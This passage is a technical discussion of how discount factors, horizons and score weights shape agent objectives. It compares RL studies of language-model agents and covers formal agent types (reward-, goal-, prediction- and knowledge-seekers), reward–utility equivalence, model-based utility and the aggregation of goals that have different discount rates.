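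Yeo and colleagues also have some evidence that favouring brevity can prevent failures. When every correct answer earned the same reward, answers grew until many of them hit the length limit, and accuracy collapsed. Training stayed stable with a reward that was higher for shorter correct answers. But that reward also penalised short wrong answers more than long ones, so we can't attribute all of the stability to favouring brevity.

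### Why the studies disagree

The studies measured delay in different units and over tasks of very different lengths.

| Study | Unit of delay | γ | Length of attempts | Effect on success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ayoub and colleagues | token | chosen to keep training accuracy | about 110 to 1,260 tokens | little change |
| Ma and colleagues | turn | 0.95 | about 14 to 34 turns | 3 to 14 points lower |
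| Liu and colleagues | turn | 0.9 | at most 6 guesses with the best strategy | found the best strategy |
| Yeo and colleagues | token | 0.999 or 0.99 for correctness | up to 14,336 tokens | worse when γ was too low |

A γ is hard to interpret without knowing whether it applies per turn or per token. If a turn contains 200 tokens, a γ of 0.95 per turn is equivalent to about 0.99974 per token. A γ of 0.99 per token is equivalent to 0.13 per turn, which discounts far more steeply than anything Ma and colleagues tried. The share of the final reward left at the first step is more informative. This is 59% for a six-guess game at 0.9 per turn, 21% for a 31-turn task at 0.95 per turn, and 0.7% for a 5,000-token answer at 0.999 per token.

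Discount strength and episode length explain much of the disagreement, but the outcome also depends on what the extra steps achieve. In the guessing game, the extra steps achieve nothing, so even a strong discount does no harm. Many of the tokens in a grade-school mathematics answer also seem unnecessary. On a hard AppWorld task, the agent may need most of its turns to find the right app, read the data and check the result. The break-even rule covers all of these cases and fits the smaller AppWorld model, but it doesn't explain why the 9-billion-parameter model lost so much on hard tasks.

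The studies also applied the discount differently. Ayoub and colleagues discounted the reward for a whole attempt, so every token in a successful attempt received the same reduction. In the other three studies, a step's credit depended on its own distance from the reward, which can leave early steps with too little credit.

Ayoub and colleagues trained with GRPO, which samples several answers to each question and scores each one against the group. GRPO usually divides these scores by their spread within the group. If all the answers are correct and differ only in length, that division can turn even a tiny discount, with γ close to 1, into a strong push towards shorter answers. This may be why they had to restrain the updates.

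Discounting with a γ below 1 raised undiscounted totals in the previous section's simulated-robot tasks because it gave the critic something easier to predict. Neither GRPO nor the method of Ma and colleagues has a critic, so their agents had less to gain from a discount.

A better test would train the same models on AppWorld with several values of γ between 0.95 and 1. By the break-even rule, a γ of 0.99 should favour the slower policy in every row of the table above except the smaller model on easy tasks. So if the problem is the strength of the discount, raising γ from 0.95 to 0.99 should restore most of the lost success. If success on hard tasks is still reduced at 0.99, the more likely cause is how training assigns credit. Running each value twice, once with the discount on whole attempts and once on individual turns, would help to separate these two explanations. The same runs could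 count delay in tokens, with γ adjusted to give the same total discount over a typical attempt.

The experiment should choose γ by success on tasks the agent hasn't trained on. Ma and colleagues had only 90 training tasks, and some of their methods did equally well on those tasks but differently on new ones. A discount that passes a check on training accuracy could still lower success on new tasks.

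## Does the intended goal settle the window and the weights?

The AppWorld agents all had the goal of completing the user's request, but with discounting they finished sooner and failed more often. That goal doesn't determine whether the saved turns are worth the lost successes. Other goals seem to determine more. For example, the goal of having as much money as possible by 1 June also specifies the last step that counts.

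### Four agents with different scores and weights

Ring and Orseau define four agents that follow the general value rule from the first section and differ only in the score u and the weights w.

| Agent | Score of a moment | Weight of a moment d steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeker | the latest reward | 1 if d is at most m, otherwise 0 |
| Goal-seeker | 1 if the inputs show that it reached the goal at this step, otherwise 0 | (1/2)^d |
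| Prediction-seeker | 1 if it predicted the input correctly, otherwise 0 | 1 if d is at most m, otherwise 0 |
| Knowledge-seeker | −ρ(h), where h is the whole history | 1 if d is exactly m, otherwise 0 |

The reward-seeker's return is the unweighted sum of its rewards over the next m steps. The sum counts each reward once because the agent scores only the latest reward at each step.

The goal-seeker can succeed at most once, so its score has to depend on all its past inputs. Otherwise, a second arrival at the goal would count too. Before weighting, success is worth 1 whenever it comes, so only the weights can give the agent a reason to succeed sooner. With weights that halve at each step, success in three steps is worth 1/8 and success in seven steps is worth 1/128.

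The prediction-seeker needs its whole history to make a good prediction, but only the prediction and the input that followed to score it. It makes a new prediction at each step, and with equal weights, its total score is the number of correct ones.

For the knowledge-seeker, ρ(h) is the probability the agent assigned, before its first step, to the inputs in h, given its actions. A surprising input rules out many of the worlds the agent had thought possible, and ρ(h) falls. The score accumulates, so counting it at one moment is enough. The score at step 100, for example, already reflects everything the agent has learned by then.

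### Swapping the weights

A goal-seeker with equal weights up to a fixed end is indifferent between succeeding at the first step and at the last. It never accepts a lower chance of success in exchange for speed, so it would choose an 80% chance at the last step over a 79% chance now. With the halving weights, by contrast, the agent prefers a 10% chance of success in three steps to certain success in seven, since 0.1 × 1/8 is more than 1/128.

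Equal weights distort the knowledge-seeker's goal in a less obvious way. Suppose the agent considers eight worlds equally likely, and each determines the result of any test. A quick test rules out four worlds at step 1. A slow test rules out none until step 3, when it rules out six. The agent has time for only one test. The table uses 1 − ρ(h), the share of worlds ruled out so far, which ranks the tests in the same order as −ρ(h).

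| Test | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Return if only step 3 counts | Return with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Slow | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

With equal weights, the agent chooses the quick test and ends up knowing less, because it counts a world ruled out at step 1 three times and a world ruled out at step 3 only once.

The designer can keep equal weights by scoring how much the agent learns at each step instead of how much it knows. The gains then add up to the final level of knowledge, so the slow test again scores best. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes later knowledge-seeking agents of this kind, which maximise the information they receive up to a last step m.

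Choosing the right weights doesn't help if the score measures the wrong thing. Leike notes that noise distracts agents that seek improbable inputs. Each toss of a fair coin halves the probability of the history, ρ(h), so ten tosses divide it by 1,024 even if the agent learns nothing about how the world works. Orseau and colleagues (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, instead score how much the agent's beliefs about the world should change, and prove that their agent doesn't treat noise as information.

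### Whether these agents postpone forever

Three of the four agents have a horizon that stays m steps ahead, which can make an agent put off a task forever. Suppose an agent can attempt its goal only once, and an attempt at step k succeeds with probability 1 − 1/k. This is the earlier waiting problem with probabilities in place of rewards. With equal weights and a sliding horizon, a goal-seeker would never act. Halving weights prevent this endless delay but lead to many failures. At step 2, the agent compares a 1/2 chance now with a 2/3 chance at half the weight, so it acts immediately and fails half the time.

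Equal weights can cause delay even when waiting brings no benefit. If success is certain now and equally certain at the next step, acting and waiting get the same score. Ring and Orseau break ties by a fixed order of actions, so if waiting comes first in that order, the agent waits at every step. Any small risk of losing the opportunity would break the tie and make the agent act.

The reward-seeker has this weakness when it can collect a reward only once. In an ongoing task, it usually has a reason to start, because an idle step loses reward. The prediction-seeker can't put off its work, because it has to predict each input as it comes.

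The knowledge-seeker is harder to judge. If only one experiment remains, the agent can run it at any time in the next m steps and know the same amount at the end, so acting now and waiting are again tied. If it has more experiments than time, each idle step reduces what it learns. But it might still prepare forever. Suppose m is 10 and the agent can spend each step either running an experiment or upgrading its instruments, which doubles what every later experiment reveals. With s upgrades followed by 10 − s experiments, it learns 2^s × (10 − s) times as much as from one experiment now. Eight or nine upgrades maximize this, so the agent upgrades. At the next step it again has ten steps ahead and makes the same choice, so it never runs an experiment.

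This case is extreme, because real instruments don't keep doubling in power. A fixed date would solve the problem, but learning more about the environment wouldn't, because an agent that already knew how the upgrades worked would make the same choice under these weights.

### What each kind of goal leaves open

Most goals that a designer might give an agent resemble one of these four or combine several of them.

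| Goal | Score of a moment | Weights | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a state once | 1 at the step of arrival | falling with time, or equal up to a deadline | how much delay a higher chance of success is worth |
| Keep a condition true | 1 at each step when it holds | equal over the period of service, or a long-run average | whether one long lapse is worse than many short ones |
| Accumulate by a date | the amount added at this step | equal up to the date | whether the total matters, or only reaching a target |
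| Learn | the knowledge gained at this step | equal up to the date when someone needs the knowledge | which knowledge counts, and the date if nobody has set one |

The second goal might describe a refrigerator that keeps vaccines cold. Sixty separate minutes of warm air lower the score as much as one warm hour does, but perhaps only the warm hour spoils the vaccines. The designer could score a longer window with a threshold, or put a thermometer inside a vial and score the latest reading.

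With the third goal, a fundraiser might choose between a guaranteed £9,000 and an even chance of £5,000 or £12,000. Adding up the money favours the £9,000, since the gamble averages £8,500. But if the money is for a £10,000 machine, only the gamble can pay for it.

The open question about the first goal matters most, because many tasks consist of reaching a state once. "As soon as possible" doesn't answer it, since an ambulance service and a furniture shop both want to arrive soon but would accept very different risks to save ten minutes. The designer has to ask the owner something more specific, such as what chance of success now would be as good as a 95% chance ten steps later. If the answer is 90%, then γ^10 = 90/95 and γ is about 0.995. Under the goal-seeker's weights, which halve at each step, the answer would be less than 0.1%.

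One answer still doesn't determine the form of the weights. A penalty of 0.005 per step also makes a rise from 90% to 95% worth ten steps of delay. But a rise from 10% to 15% is worth ten steps under the penalty and 75 under discounting, because the penalty depends on the difference between the two chances and discounting depends on their ratio. The owner would need to answer at least one more question, and may never have thought about it.

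### Goals as rankings of whole histories

Some theorists would say that this gives the window and the weights too much importance. They see a goal as a ranking of whole histories and of gambles between them, and u and w as only ways of writing that ranking down. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* shows that rewards can represent any such ranking that satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The reward for a new step can be the amount by which that step changes the utility of the history, and these rewards add up to the final utility without discounting. The agent may need to remember its whole history to calculate them.

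The goal-seeker gives this view some support. Suppose it scored 1 at every step from its success onwards, instead of only once. If the weights halve at each step and the future is endless, this doubles the value of every plan, so the agent's choices stay the same. If ten steps are weighted equally, success would score 10 at the first step and 1 at the last, which is the same as scoring once with weights that fall from 10 to 1. So the goal can't be inferred from the score alone or the weights alone.

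*Utility versus Reward function*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, works out when a utility function and a reward function are equivalent. A utility function rates whole worlds, while a reward function rates each history as it grows. If the number of steps is fixed, a designer can always convert one into the other. To convert utility into reward, the designer picks any default policy and rewards each step by the change in expected utility, assuming the agent follows the default from then on.

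Suppose a robot's utility is 1 if a parcel arrives today and 0 if it doesn't, and the default is to drive along the main road. The expected utility is 0.6 at the start, 0.8 once the robot has crossed a bridge and 1 on arrival. The rewards are 0.2 for crossing and 0.2 for arriving, or 0.4 in total. If the robot breaks down after the bridge, it gets 0.2 and then −0.8, a total of −0.6. The total is always the final utility minus 0.6, so both descriptions lead to the same choices.

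The designer can add a discount factor without changing the goal by rescaling the rewards. If γ is 0.9, dividing the reward at step k by 0.9^k cancels the discount. A reward of 0.2 becomes about 0.57 at step 10 and about 7,500 at step 100. An agent can therefore discount steeply and still have no preference for early success.

With an endless future, the equivalence holds fully in only one direction. Any bounded reward function with discounting has a matching utility function. A utility function can be converted into rewards if it asymptotically ignores the future, meaning that what the agent does later matters less and less as its history grows, but those rewards may have no upper limit.

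Armstrong's counterexample is an agent that gets a utility of 1 if it chooses action a forever and 0 if it ever chooses b. If the default policy is to choose b, expected utility is 0 at every step, so every reward is 0 and the agent has no reason to prefer a. If the default is instead always to choose a, the first b earns −1, which represents the goal exactly. But neither default works for the goal of choosing b infinitely often, because no finite number of choices brings the agent closer to it.

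The proofs also assume exact probabilities. In the parcel example, an error in the expected utility after the bridge would cancel out, but an error in the final utility would not. If the expected utility after the bridge should have been 0.7, the reward for crossing is 0.1 too high and the reward for arriving is 0.1 too low.

Wyeth and Hutter also give utilities to whole histories, but they guarantee a best policy by requiring utility to be continuous, which means that histories that agree for long enough have almost the same utility. The waiting problem violates this condition. An agent that waits a million steps and then stops has a utility close to 1, and one that never stops has a utility of 0, although their histories are identical for a million steps. So someone who starts from a ranking still has to consider how the far future counts.

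Rewards that depend only on the latest step can't express every goal. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel and colleagues, 2021) proves this for several ways of defining a task. For example, suppose a robot alternates between two rooms, and its owner wants it to press the same button in both but doesn't mind which. Let the rewards be L1 and R1 for the left and right buttons in room 1, and L2 and R2 in room 2. If left-left and right-right are equally good and both better than left-right and right-left, then (L1 + L2) + (R1 + R2) must exceed (L1 + R2) + (R1 + L2). But these sums are equal because they contain the same four rewards, and they stay equal if the rewards in room 2 are discounted. The robot needs a record of the button it last pressed.

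The ranking view is right that several combinations of window and weights can express the same goal. But an owner who can't say whether a 90% chance of success now is better or worse than a 95% chance ten steps later doesn't yet have a full ranking, and converting one combination into another won't supply that judgement. In practice, Armstrong finds utility functions most useful when the designer knows the ideal outcome, and reward functions most useful when the designer knows good local moves.

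### Scoring the world instead of the inputs

All four of Ring and Orseau's agents calculate their scores from what they have observed. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) argues that the score should instead depend on the state of the world that the agent infers. His main concern was agents that tamper with their own inputs, but the objection also matters for agents that don't. He gives the example of caring about his dogs while they are out of sight. He believes they are resting in the kitchen, and judges their happiness by that belief instead of by what he can see.

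The proposal has two steps. The agent uses its history h to find the most probable model of its environment. It then scores each course of events z that the model allows, and weights the scores by probability:

u(h) = the sum, over all z, of P(z | h, model) × score(h, z)

Suppose a robot has left a parcel on a doorstep, and at each time step there is a 2% chance that someone steals it. After ten steps, the probability that the parcel is still there is 0.98^10, or about 0.82, so the robot's score is 0.82. If the robot scored only what its camera showed, its score would drop to 0 as soon as it turned away, so it would do best to keep looking at the parcel. Beren Millidge's *AGI will have learnt utility functions* (2023) calls this a severe lack of object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when nobody sees them.

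The robot's score depends on all its inputs, because any of them could help it infer where the parcel is, but it depends on the world at only one moment. Much of the apparent need for a long window may arise because designers use past inputs to stand in for a present fact. Even if the agent infers the state, it still needs a window when the goal itself concerns a stretch of time, as with the patient's pills. Inferring the state also has no effect on the weights.

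Hibbard's agents also have a reason to keep observing. In one of his examples, an agent scores 1 when it correctly guesses the next value of a variable that can change only at every fourth step, and then at random. If the agent watches, it is always right on three steps out of four and right half the time on the fourth, so it averages 0.875. If it stops watching, it averages 0.5. But watching helps this agent because its score depends on its guess. Looking at the parcel would raise the robot's expected score only if the robot could do something about a theft.

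The main difficulty is that the designer must describe the goal before the agent has learned its model. A description such as "John Smith is healthy" has to match something in the model, but it may match nothing or several things. Hibbard accepts that this can't work in a completely unknown environment, but expects designers to know enough about the physical world. If the agent keeps learning, the match may change, so the same history could later get a different score.

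*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* drops even the assumption that the reward is a function of the inputs. The agent can only estimate the reward, and doing so requires an experiment that may use a lot of resources.

### Combining goals with different discount rates

Even if each goal settles its own window and weights, a combination of goals may not. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives the example of someone who can either work or play at each step. Playing gives a reward of 0.5 and has a discount factor of 0.5, since the person cares mostly about playing today. Working gives a reward of 0.3 and has a discount factor of 0.9. The value of a plan is the sum of its values for the two goals.

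| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play once and then work. But at the next step the person faces the same table, plays again, and ends up following the worst of the four plans.

No single discount factor with a fixed reward for each action can produce this ranking. Under such a rule, adding a step of play to the start of two plans doesn't change their order. Since playing once and then working beats always working, playing twice and then working would have to beat playing once and then working, but in this ranking it doesn't.

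Pitis proves that the problem is general. He assumes that the separate goals and their combination all satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and lead to consistent plans. He also assumes that two plans that rank equally under every goal also rank equally under the combination. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that the combined value is a weighted sum of the separate values, plus a constant.

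If two plans are equally good for the first goal but not for the second, the difference in their value comes entirely from the second goal. Adding the same step in front of both plans multiplies that difference by the second goal's discount factor, so the combined discount factor must equal the second goal's. By the same argument with the goals exchanged, it must also equal the first goal's. In the example, it would have to be both 0.5 and 0.9, which is impossible.

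The solution is to track how much each goal has already been discounted. The agent stores one number per goal and multiplies it by that goal's discount factor at every step. In the example, it then only needs to compare what each action adds.

| Step | Play adds | Work adds | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | play |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.270 | work |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.243 | work |
| 3 | 0.063 | 0.219 | work |

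With the stored numbers, the agent plays once and then works forever, as planned. An agent without them sees the row for step 0 every time. The stored numbers make the rewards depend on history, even though each goal on its own needs only the latest action. Storing one number per goal still takes far less memory than storing the whole history. Language-model training that discounts correctness and repetition separately also combines goals with different discount rates.

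The theorem would not apply if all the goals had the same discount factor. Pitis asks whether there is an objective rate that everyone ought to use, but leaves the question open. A household robot that serves two people has no obvious reason to assume they are equally patient. Pitis also leaves the combined discount factor undetermined. Different values lead to the same choices from any given history if the stored numbers change to match, but they can affect how situations with different pasts compare.

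A more serious objection is that the first moment's preferences determine the choices at all later moments. After ten steps, play has only 0.3% of its original weight relative to work, so the more patient goal almost completely determines the choice, although the person at step 10 may enjoy playing as much as ever. Maximising the average value over the agent's life doesn't solve this well either. Among policies that always choose the same action, it selects constant work, and it misses the first step of play, which would benefit the person now without making later decision-makers worse off.

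Pitis suggests a compromise called historical discounting. At each step, the agent mixes the faded weights with fresh ones, giving the faded weights a share η (eta) between 0 and 1. He tested this in a version of the example where the person gradually comes to prefer playing once every ten steps. With η at 0, the agent plays for five steps before it settles into that routine, and the plan is worth 2.635 by the first moment's preferences. With η at 0.9, it plays once, works for 14 steps and then adopts the routine, for a value of 3.105. With η at 1, it plays once and works forever, which earns the full 3.2 but ignores the change in preferences. With η at 0.98, the plan is worth almost as much, at 3.198, but the agent delays the new routine for 50 steps.
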